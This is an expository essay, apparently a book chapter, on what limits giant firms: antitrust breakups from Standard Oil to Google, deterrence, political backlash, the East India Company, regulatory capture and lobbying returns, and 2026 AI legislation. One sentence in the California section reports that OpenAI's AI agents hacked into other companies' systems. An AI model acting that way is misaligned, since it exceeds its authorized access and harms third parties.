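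A firm that wins its customers by making a better product breaks no law, however large it gets. If an organization outgrew all the others purely by improving itself, an American court would have no grounds to stop it.

When a firm has broken the law, a court can order a structural remedy, which splits the firm or makes it sell a part. It can also forbid certain conduct or make the firm license its patents. A firm that shrinks after such an order may have been shrinking already, so to judge the order's effect we need to know how the firm was doing beforehand, what the order changed, and what became of the pieces.

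### Standard Oil

Standard Oil had 82 percent of American refining capacity in 1899. Its critics accused it of bullying railroads and keeping independent oil companies out of its pipelines. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that it had tried to monopolize the industry. The breakup left 38 separate companies, by Crandall and Winston's count.

By 1911, Standard Oil's market share had already fallen to 64 percent. Drillers had found oil in new regions, where well-funded rivals such as Gulf and the Texas Company had grown up. Standard's share had been falling by 1.5 points a year before the breakup decree, and at that rate it would have reached about 50 percent by 1920 without any breakup. In 1920, the successor companies together sold 50 percent of refined products. The 1911 and 1920 figures measure slightly different things, but they provide no evidence that the decree sped up the decline.

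The breakup also left the owners in place. John D. Rockefeller held about a quarter of Standard Oil before the breakup and about a quarter of each successor afterwards, so he had little reason to want them to undercut one another. Crandall and Winston found no statistically significant change in crude oil prices after the breakup, but they had only six years of post-breakup data and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

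Some of Standard Oil's decline before 1911 may have been an effect of earlier antitrust enforcement, so the decline does not quite show that antitrust was irrelevant. States had been suing the company since the 1890s, and Texas used its own antitrust laws to make it hard for the company to operate there. Its competitors Gulf and the Texas Company both started on Texas oil.

The companies split off from Standard Oil did well, and many of their shares roughly doubled in price within about a year. At one of them, Standard Oil of Indiana, a chemist named William Burton had developed a way to get much more gasoline out of each barrel by heating heavy oil under pressure. Head office in New York had refused to pay for the equipment, which it thought might explode. After the breakup, Indiana's own directors paid for it, and the process was in commercial use by 1913. This is only one case, but it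 fits Williamson's view that innovation suffers when a division has to answer to a distant head office, and it suggests that a breakup can cap a firm's market share and still let its parts improve faster.

Many of Standard Oil's successors later merged with each other or with outsiders. The two largest, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999. The combined company was far larger than Standard Oil had ever been, but it had a much smaller share of a much larger industry. The decree may have helped limit the share of the oil business one firm could own, but it did not keep oil companies small.

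### The 1956 decree against AT&T

AT&T ran the Bell System, which provided most of the country's local telephone service and nearly all of its long-distance service. It bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. In 1949 the government accused it of shutting other manufacturers out of the equipment market. AT&T's position was not weakening at the time. In a 1956 settlement, it kept Western Electric in return for agreeing to stay out of most other businesses and to license all its existing patents royalty-free.

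In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated the effect of the decree's free licenses by comparing the number of later patents that built on Bell's inventions with the number that built on closely matched patents held by other owners. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the decree. They found that follow-on innovation rose by 17 percent, mostly because of young and small companies.

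In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. This is probably because a free patent was of little use to someone with a better telephone switch as long as the main customer supplied its own switches.

The decree left Bell's telephone business as large as before but made it harder for Bell to keep its inventions to itself. Hanson had listed information leaks among the things that stop one competitor from pulling far ahead, and the court settlement created a large leak. However, a count of follow-on patents does not measure what the inventions were worth, and the free licenses covered only patents that Bell already held.

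### The 1984 breakup and the mergers that followed

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms in 1984. It kept its long-distance business and its equipment maker.

AT&T already faced some competition in long-distance calls from MCI, a smaller company, but it still had about 90 percent of that market in 1984. By the late 1990s it had less than half, and prices had fallen too. Crandall and Winston accept that consumers gained, but they credit one clause in the settlement, which required the local companies to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. Canada imposed the same rule in 1993 without breaking up any company, and competition developed faster there than in the United States.

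The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, could have made such a rule itself, but in 1974 it was trying to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service. The antitrust case therefore overcame, among other things, a protection that another arm of the government had given AT&T.

Critics of breakups worry that smaller firms will do less research, a concern that applied to AT&T because it owned Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American patenting related to telecommunications rose by 19 percent after the breakup. The increase came from companies unconnected with Bell. Bell's successors patented less than before but produced no fewer top inventions. The breakup may have reduced research inside the old Bell companies, but the industry as a whole became more inventive. Watzinger and Schnitzer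 still caution, in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), that a breakup could have enormous costs, and that courts should order one only if the benefits are large and no cheaper remedy would bring them.

The separated companies began to recombine in the late 1990s. Southwestern Bell, one of the seven regional firms, bought two of the others in those years. It bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name, then bought a third regional firm the following year. Two others merged in 1997 and became the core of Verizon. A fiber-network company bought the last one in 2000.

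These mergers are evidence that the breakup had limited the size of the regional companies. The companies combined once the law allowed it, so their internal limits must have been higher than the size at which the court had left them. Merging did not necessarily make them more efficient, since managers often like to run a bigger company. By then cable and mobile companies were competing for the same customers, so the mergers did not restore the old monopoly.

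### Other old cases, IBM and Microsoft

The Supreme Court also found against American Tobacco in 1911, and a lower court divided its cigarette business among three companies. According to Crandall and Winston, the three competed through advertising but hardly at all on price. Their rate of profit between 1912 and 1949 was about the same as American Tobacco's before the breakup.

Alcoa produced or imported 90 percent of America's aluminum in the late 1930s. An appeals court ruled in 1945 that it had monopolized the market, but no court ever split it. Reynolds and Kaiser became competitors because the government assigned them most of the aluminum plants it had built during the war. Their competition reduced Alcoa's market share by more than half between 1937 and 1955, but Alcoa's output more than quadrupled over the same period.

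IBM's case was larger and ended with no remedy. The Justice Department sued in 1969 over IBM's dominance of mainframe computers and dropped the case in 1982, partly because the market had changed so much. The suit may still have had an effect. IBM began selling its software separately from its machines in 1969, and *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) credits antitrust policy for this and argues that it opened the market to start-ups. IBM also had commercial reasons for the change, so we cannot be sure how much the suit contributed.

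In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into one company for its Windows operating system and another for its other software. An appeals court overturned that order in 2001, though it agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Microsoft settled for restrictions on its conduct and kept its dominance of desktop computers, but it failed to dominate search engines or smartphones. Bill Gates said in 2019 that Microsoft would have won the smartphone market if the case had not distracted him. Gates has an interest in blaming the case, and Microsoft had other problems with phones. But if he is even partly right, the case limited Microsoft by using up its managers' attention, the scarce resource in Kaldor's and Garicano's accounts of why firms stop growing.

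### Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple

American authorities sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default on their devices. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, and noted that generative AI had changed the market since the case began. He ordered Google to give competitors some of its search data and results. He also banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying for default placement.

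By late 2026 these remedies were still not working. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that at an October hearing, nearly a year after issuing his final orders, Mehta complained about the slow preparations.

Both sides have appealed. State officials argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it earned its dominance (Koenig 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). If the appeals court agrees with Google, the case against it fails, because American law allows a monopoly that a firm has earned.

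A second case concerns the technology Google uses to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of this business. The government wanted her to make Google sell its ad exchange, where advertisers bid for space, but she refused on September 2, 2026. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), Google must instead make its tools work with an open industry standard, let publishers take their data elsewhere, and accept six years of supervision. Google plans to appeal the ruling that it broke the law. Koenig's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* (2026) reports that the government may appeal the refusal to order a breakup. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported in November that the two sides were still working out the details of the final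 judgment.

The Federal Trade Commission wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He had to decide whether Meta had a monopoly at that time, and he found that it did not, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed, and the appeals court in Washington will hear arguments in this case and the Google search case in January 2027 (Perlman (2026), *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

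The cases against Amazon and Apple are at an earlier stage. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, accusing it of punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere, and a judge scheduled the trial for February 2027. The Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, alleging that it made it hard for users to leave the iPhone. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss that case.

No American court in these cases has so far ordered a breakup that survived, partly because of delay. Six years passed between the first Google suit and the hearing at which Mehta complained. That is slow for almost any market, and in a fast-moving one a firm can gain or lose its dominance before a remedy takes effect.

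Antitrust law may also hinder efforts to slow the whole AI industry. On September 18, 2026, a group of subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to Legal 500, the complaint relies on Amodei's public call for "coordinated pacing" and on other executives' support for it. The suit may fail because a public endorsement is not an agreement. Still, it shows how antitrust law can discourage firms from slowing down together, as well as stop one firm from pulling ahead of its rivals.

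### Do consumers gain from enforcement?

Crandall and Winston reviewed landmark monopoly cases such as Standard Oil and AT&T, along with studies of price-fixing and mergers. They found little evidence that enforcement had helped consumers and recommended that the government prosecute only the worst violations until somebody produced better evidence. Crandall disclosed that he had consulted for Microsoft and several telecommunications companies.

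The evidence on price-fixing includes a study of 25 cases between 1973 and 1984. Four years after prosecutors charged the cartels, prices were on average 7 percent higher, after adjusting for other influences, although they should have fallen if the cartels had been keeping them high. One explanation, suggested in the study, is that some cartels cut costs by sharing advertising and research. Another possible explanation is that firms facing claims for damages kept their prices up because a sudden cut would look like an admission.

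In *Comment on Crandall and Winston* (Connor, 2004), the agricultural economist John Connor says that the five price-fixing studies Crandall and Winston discuss make up less than 2 percent of the research measuring how price-fixing affects prices, and that the selection of studies is biased.

For mergers, Crandall and Winston compared the gap between prices and costs in 20 broad manufacturing industries from 1984 to 1996 with the outcomes of merger cases two years earlier. Blocking mergers had no statistically significant effect on the gap. When the government tried to block a merger and failed, the gap narrowed, which suggests that some of the mergers it opposed were good for customers. But the industries were so broad that the effect of one merger could easily disappear. Stopping two bakeries from merging, for instance, might change the price of bread a good deal without much effect on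 the average for the whole food industry. The data also included only nine cases that went to a verdict.

In *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (2024), Babina, Barkai and colleagues collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. When a suit concerned a local industry in one state, they compared that industry with the same industry in other states. If the government sued road builders in Ohio, for example, road builders elsewhere would show roughly what would have happened in Ohio without the suit.

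Employment rose by 5.4 percent and new business formation by 4.1 percent relative to the comparison states, and the increase in employment persisted. Total pay rose more than employment, while sales showed no clear increase. Babina and colleagues conclude that firms were probably producing more and charging less.

This conclusion is plausible, but the study could not measure prices and quantities separately, and the same figures could mean that each worker was producing less. The government also chooses where to sue, and the places it chose might have grown anyway. Comparing them with other states removes nationwide trends but does not fully solve this problem. The study's main weakness as evidence about what bounded giant firms is that it covers local industries. It is good evidence that enforcement can make markets more active, but much weaker evidence about whether a court can restrain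 a firm like Standard Oil.

### Deterrence

The review by Crandall and Winston is also limited because data on court cases cannot show how much antitrust law deters firms from anticompetitive conduct. Baker (2003) argues in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* that this deterrence is the main benefit of antitrust.

Suppose fifty pairs of rival firms could each gain $10 million by fixing prices. If the authorities catch 30 percent of such pairs and fine each one $50 million, the expected penalty is $15 million, and none of the pairs fixes prices. There are no cases to study, so researchers find no benefits from prosecution. If the authorities catch only 10 percent, the expected penalty falls to $5 million, all fifty pairs fix prices, and about five end up in court. Researchers who studied those five cases would see only a small part of the harm that weaker enforcement had done.

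To measure deterrence, economists have to look at times and places with little enforcement. Baker reviewed this kind of evidence and concluded that the benefits of enforcement seem far larger than what the government and firms spend on it. Crandall and Winston read similar evidence differently. In 1933 the American government suspended antitrust law for some industries, and one study found that prices there did not rise, although conditions during the Great Depression were unusual. Another study compared mergers in the United States with those in Canada, where the law barely restricted them until 1985. It looked at the share prices of the merging firms' competitors, which should rise if investors expect a merger to raise prices across the industry. If American law was deterring harmful mergers, the mergers that went ahead should have looked less harmful than Canadian ones, but they did not.

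Crandall and Winston suspect that deterrence exists but is small. They complain that Baker never estimates its size, that most of his examples come from before the recent growth in competition, and that fear of a lawsuit can also deter useful mergers and price cuts. The last objection matters because a law that discourages growth of every kind could look effective at bounding firms while making their customers worse off.

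Fines have to be large to deter a very profitable firm. In 2019 the European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion, about $1.7 billion, over contracts that restricted rivals' search advertisements. A court annulled the fine in 2024, and Digiday reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended that the high court set aside that judgment. Google's parent company earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so the fine equaled about six days of that year's profit.

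U.S. Steel shows how hard it is to tell from one firm's history whether the threat of a breakup restrained it. People have suggested that the company let its market share shrink because it feared being broken up like Standard Oil. Crandall and Winston cite research that attributes the decline to high costs instead. The Supreme Court refused to break up U.S. Steel in 1920, and the company continued to lose share. Oil and steel are different industries, but the comparison makes it harder to argue that a dominant firm keeps its position unless a court intervenes.

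### Large firms without antitrust law

Britain had no general law for investigating monopolies until 1948, and German courts in the early twentieth century enforced cartel agreements to keep prices up. If antitrust had been the main limit on firm size, we would expect much larger firms in these countries. But Stigler compared the same industries in England and the United States and concluded that the Sherman Act had reduced American concentration only slightly.

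Firms may have less need to merge when cartels are legal. Five cement makers that can agree on a price get much of the benefit of monopoly without having to run one big company. In the United States, the Sherman Act made such agreements illegal years before the courts began to break up large mergers. More than 1,800 American firms disappeared through mergers between 1895 and 1904. The economist George Bittlingmayer argued that the ban on cartels helped cause this wave. If so, early antitrust law made some firms larger than they would otherwise have been. Railroads and new methods of mass production also encouraged firms to merge, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

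Even in the United States, antitrust enforcement was often weak. *History and Turning the Antitrust Page* (2021) disputes that the mid-twentieth century was a golden age of antitrust, finding that enforcement was uneven and large corporations kept a good deal of market power.

Something else must have limited firms where antitrust was weak. The British giants Hannah describes faced foreign competitors under free trade, and cartel members limited one another by sharing out the market. Neither would have stopped a firm from expanding into one unrelated industry after another. The most likely limits on that kind of growth are internal, such as the weaker incentives and scarce attention that come with managing many different businesses.

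Japan's large business groups, called keiretsu, suggest that firms can also fall behind when no court restrains them. Frey argues that Japan's looser competition rules let manufacturers own stakes in their suppliers and coordinate closely with them. By 1980 Japanese autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. But most Japanese research went into making existing products better and cheaper. When the computer industry turned to software, the same close ties slowed the groups down and kept out newcomers, and American start-ups took the lead.

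Frey thinks stronger antitrust policy was an important part of America's advantage. But Japan and the United States also differed in how easily start-ups could raise money and how often engineers changed jobs, and Japan's property and stock markets crashed at the start of the 1990s, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much antitrust policy mattered. The comparison does suggest that a large, efficient group facing little antitrust pressure at home can still fall behind when the technology changes.

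## Political backlash, lobbying and regulatory capture

An American court can break up a dominant firm only if the firm has broken the law, but a legislature can change the law. If enough people dislike what a company does or fear its power, the legislature can tax it, ban part of its business or take it over without proving that anyone did anything wrong.

Political backlash happens when the harm a firm does, or its visible power, creates opponents who win measures against it. In 1997, for example, a new British government imposed a one-off tax of about £5 billion on privatized utilities after years of public anger about their profits and executive pay. In 1938, Mexico expropriated the foreign companies that produced most of its oil after they defied a court ruling in a wage dispute.

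Political backlash limits a firm's growth only if the firm's opponents gain strength faster than it does. A bigger firm affects more people and is a more tempting target, but it also has more money to spend on politics and more employees and suppliers who will vote to protect it.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company had more power of its own than almost any other firm in history. A royal charter of 1600 gave this private, shareholder-owned company a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which had a larger population than Britain. By the 1820s its army had more than 200,000 soldiers.

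The taxes made the Company look rich. Its shareholders voted themselves higher dividends, and from 1767 the British government demanded £400,000 a year. But wars and administration used up much of the money. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed many people in Bengal, perhaps millions. Unsold tea piled up in the Company's London warehouses, partly because smugglers sold tea more cheaply. When a banking panic in June 1772 made loans hard to get, the Company could not pay its debts and asked the government for help.

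Much of the trouble was internal. A letter took around six months to reach Bengal, so the directors in London waited about a year for a reply. They paid their officials in India low salaries and let them trade for themselves, and many of these men grew rich on trade, gifts and bribes. An official could send his fortune home by paying it into the Company's treasury in Calcutta in return for a bill that the directors had to pay in London. The directors had little control over how many of these bills arrived. Shareholders could have demanded better management, but some held shares mainly to influence who got jobs in India. Adam Smith wrote that a vote gave such a man a share, "though not in the plunder, yet in the appointment of the plunderers".

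In 1773 Parliament both rescued and restrained the Company. It lent £1.4 million and limited dividends to 6 percent until the Company repaid the loan. The Regulating Act put a governor-general and council in charge of Bengal and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and revenue. The Tea Act let the Company ship its surplus tea directly to America on favorable terms. American merchants and smugglers feared being undercut, and in December protesters in Boston threw the tea into the harbor.

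The Company could also defend itself in Parliament. In 1695, an inquiry found that it was spending large sums on bribes to protect its charter. When Charles James Fox proposed in 1783 to hand its government of India to commissioners chosen by Parliament, the Company campaigned against the bill, the king put pressure on the House of Lords, and Fox's government fell. William Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control through which ministers could overrule the directors on political and military matters, but the directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

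Pitt's act also declared conquest in India contrary to national policy, but the conquests continued. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, took over large territories without waiting for the directors' approval, and ministers in London had almost as much trouble as the directors controlling someone six months away. By the 1850s the Company ruled most of India, either directly or through dependent princes.

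Parliament restricted the Company's trade much more successfully. Merchants and manufacturers in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow wanted to sell to India themselves, and in 1813 they persuaded Parliament to end the Company's monopoly there, except on tea. An act of 1833 ended its monopoly of the China trade and then all its trading. Shareholders kept a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent a year, paid out of Indian taxes. The people who paid those taxes had suffered far more from the Company than the merchants had, but they had no vote in Britain, and Parliament responded to those with access to politicians rather than to those most harmed.

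After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the East India Company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858. Most of the administration carried on under the Crown.

The Company's internal failures nearly ended it in 1772, and it may have survived only because Parliament lent it money. Parliament later took away its trade and its independence, but its territory and army kept growing for decades under government supervision. The political check limited what the Company could do for its shareholders, but did very little to limit the size of the organization that ruled India.

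### How an industry acquires its regulation

In 1783 the Company fought off a law it disliked, but industries can also obtain laws they want. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator toward the interests of the industry it regulates. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in Stigler's article.

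His argument is about who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a law raises the profits of ten firms by $10 million each and costs a hundred million customers $1.50 each. The customers lose $150 million in total, while the firms gain only $100 million. But each firm can sensibly spend a million dollars on lobbyists, while a customer who spent an afternoon reading about the law would lose more than $1.50 worth of time. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that small, compact groups organize more easily than large, scattered ones.

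Customers also cannot vote on the law by itself. They elect a representative who will decide hundreds of questions, most of which customers know little about. A representative who refuses the ten firms will face determined opposition from all ten and will probably gain few supporters among customers.

Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually prefer protection from new competitors to a cash subsidy, because the subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year at the time, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. A captured regulator therefore removes two external checks, because it goes easy on the industry and keeps rivals out.

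Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and railroads wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their business. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and stricter ones where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks competed best. Both patterns fit a contest between interest groups, but limits were also looser where the roads were better, as we would expect if regulators were simply protecting the roads. He also tried to explain when states began licensing eleven occupations, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and its main example is Stigler's line about regulation "as a rule".

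Stigler described one limit on what an industry can get from government, which is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. An industry can therefore win protection that holds back its own biggest members, so capture is a poor way for any one of them to grow without limit.

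### Politicians also need voters

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, amended the theory in 1976. A politician needs votes from customers as well as support from the industry, and has to trade one against the other. Near the monopoly price, a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing but helps customers right away. A politician who loses any support from high prices will therefore not give the industry everything it wants.

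A small example shows how far short. If a product costs $20 to make and customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, the industry's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). This is highest at a price of $60, where it comes to $1,600. The benefit to customers, beyond what they pay, is (100 − p)²/2. A politician who cares half as much about a dollar for customers as about a dollar for the industry will choose the price that maximizes

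(p − 20)(100 − p) + ½ · (100 − p)²/2.

That price is about $47. Compared with the monopoly price, the industry loses $178, or 11 percent of its profit, and customers gain $622. If customers then become angry enough that the politician gives both groups equal weight, the best price falls to $20 and the profit disappears. In this model, capture and backlash result from the same calculation, and an industry can go from one to the other without any change in lobbying law or in politicians' honesty.

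Peltzman's later writing on Stigler is also less absolute than the original. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can protect the public and still weaken competition. American drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which is very costly, and large firms can bear the expense more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 made many small banks give up for a similar reason. If a safety rule helps big firms, we still need to ask whether it makes people safer and whether a cheaper rule would have worked as well.

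### What lobbying earns

The value of a favorable law is usually very hard to measure, but an American law of 2004 was an exception. For one year, it let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35 percent, and they had to disclose how much they brought back. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, compared the tax savings with the firms' lobbying spending and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar. Tax Research UK's *22,000%* repeats a newspaper's totals for the study, in which 93 firms spent $283 million and saved over $62 billion.

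This figure is an average for a campaign that won. If only one in twenty such campaigns succeeds and all cost the same, the return on the twenty together is about $11 per dollar, which is still excellent. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), Mazza says nobody knows whether the return was typical. The companies could also have left their money abroad and put off the American tax, so the real gain was probably smaller than the difference between the two rates.

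Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to estimate how much a firm gained from additional lobbying. Firms with a lot of money abroad had more reason to lobby and also saved more tax, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of lobbying. To address this, the researchers used how conservative each firm's main ally was, meaning the member of Congress to whom it had given the most. A firm with a strongly conservative ally needed to lobby less, because the ally favored lower taxes anyway. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, around a seventh of the earlier estimate.

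The method works only if an ally's politics affected a firm's savings solely through its political spending, which is hard to verify. Both estimates also concern one unusual law. Even so, a return of 32 to 1 is far above what firms earn on ordinary investments.

It is less clear that the tax break helped companies grow. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which each dollar brought home raised payments to shareholders by 60 to 92 cents. Another study found that firms that already had plenty of money barely changed their payouts, but didn't increase their domestic investment either. Lobbying can make a firm's owners richer without making the firm larger or better at what it does.

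### Larger firms and political connections

Lobbying would be a bigger threat to the political check if firms did more of it as they grew. They might, partly because a favorable law helps the whole industry, including firms that paid nothing for it. If a dollar of lobbying brings in $1.50 and two equal rivals share the benefit, each gets 75 cents, so neither will spend the dollar. If they merge, the combined firm gets the full $1.50.

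In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti examined whether companies spend more on politics after merging, using data on American mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They compared each merged company's spending with the combined spending of the separate companies before the merger, so that combining their budgets would not count as an increase. Lobbying tended to rise after mergers, and some companies set up their first in-house lobbying teams. The evidence for higher campaign contributions was weaker. But companies choose when to merge, and one that expects its industry to change may both buy competitors and increase its lobbying for that reason, so the mergers may not have caused the rise.

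*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) uses data on Italian firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 to identify which firms employed local politicians. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to employ them, and much less likely to innovate. Firms that employed politicians survived longer and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity.

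Successful firms may attract politicians, so the researchers compared firms whose politicians' parties had narrowly won local elections with firms whose politicians' parties had narrowly lost. Luck decides many close elections, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. The winners' firms still grew more without becoming more productive. This is strong evidence that political connections can make a firm larger without making it improve itself any faster. The lower innovation of market leaders is weaker evidence, because the close-election comparison does not show whether connections caused it.

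Political connections probably matter most where one party holds most of the power. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, describes how rules that favored selected groups reduced competition and raised profits in farming, construction and finance, while the banks reportedly became less efficient. It attributes the slower spread of such arrangements in Czechia to stronger institutions. It presents its evidence as suggestive. Stigler had predicted something similar, reasoning that a party that fears losing the next election cannot charge too much for its favors or ignore voters for too long.

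### Too little money, and too many claims of capture

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that if political spending earned 32 or 220 times its cost, firms should spend far more than they did. Campaigns for national office in the 2000 election cycle cost about $3 billion in total, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. Most of the campaign money came from individuals, and the researchers thought that people give mainly because they enjoy taking part in politics, as they might give to a charity. They also reviewed about forty studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against what the donors wanted.

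This makes it hard to believe that campaign contributions routinely buy laws. It explains less about the returns in the 2004 case, which came mostly from lobbying. Lobbyists can provide information, draft clauses and keep a subject on the agenda without changing how anyone votes. A little spending may also be enough if politicians fear much more. A group that announces a $100 million fund can frighten many candidates while spending against only one of them.

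Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that people claim capture far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited, they wrote that a researcher should first say what the public interest required, then show that regulation moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and worked to cause it. They also distinguished weak capture, where an industry skews a rule in its favor but the rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule.

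By this standard, an industry's support for a law proves very little. A law that closes liquor stores on Sundays can please both churches and bootleggers. We can't judge from the bootleggers' support whether the law reduces drunkenness.

### OpenAI and California's audit laws

OpenAI lobbied in 2025 against SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to avoid rules that duplicated federal and European ones. A year later, after its AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, the company asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing.

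*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thinks the stricter rules would act as a "moat" by burdening smaller competitors, but adds that they may also be necessary. His company might gain customers from such rules.

On September 9, 2026, California adopted two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI endorsed both that day. Lehane (2026) wrote in the company's announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because it expected them to add to a patchwork of conflicting standards, according to Xinhua's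 *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two state laws. From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone not registered with the state from auditing compliance with California's AI laws. It also sets rules on auditors' independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for organizations that assess AI risks. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from a model, any audit it had is relevant to the case but does not settle it.

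Stigler's theory suggests looking first at the auditors. Registration restricts who may do their work, just as licensing does for the occupations he studied, and it could let established audit firms charge more. The benefit to AI companies is less obvious. An audit might help a large company defend itself in court, and a small company might be unable to afford one. But OpenAI also asked that national safety rules apply only to the few best-funded laboratories and exempt start-ups, which suggests it was not trying to burden them. The request would still be consistent with wanting to slow down other large laboratories.

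This evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. OpenAI acted to support the laws, but nobody has shown that the laws moved regulation away from the public interest, or that OpenAI wanted them to. The laws may do little good as long as audits are optional, but on September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to study stronger measures, including placing independent assessors inside the leading AI companies.

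Business also lost some fights in Sacramento. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Newsom signed a law that bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, despite opposition from the state's main business lobby. A federation of labor unions had sponsored the bill. This can still fit Stigler's theory, because unions are also organized interests.

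### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on what it calls "Super Intelligence". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to read the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes these promises and notes that they create no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord does not specify how to test a model.

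*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks its promises might be embarrassed but would not be fined, so the accord is a weak external check. The outside auditors could make it stronger if their findings are published, because journalists and legislators could then act on them.

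The accord doesn't keep out competitors or fix prices, so it is not capture in Stigler's original sense. It would be closer to capture if the companies had used it to prevent a binding law. That is possible, but OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier, and ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* points out that the accord leaves room for later legislation. A president who opposed regulation could also have produced the same document without pressure from the companies.

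### The 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors backed opposing political groups in the congressional elections that November. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light federal regulation. Public First wanted stricter rules. Its affiliate, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

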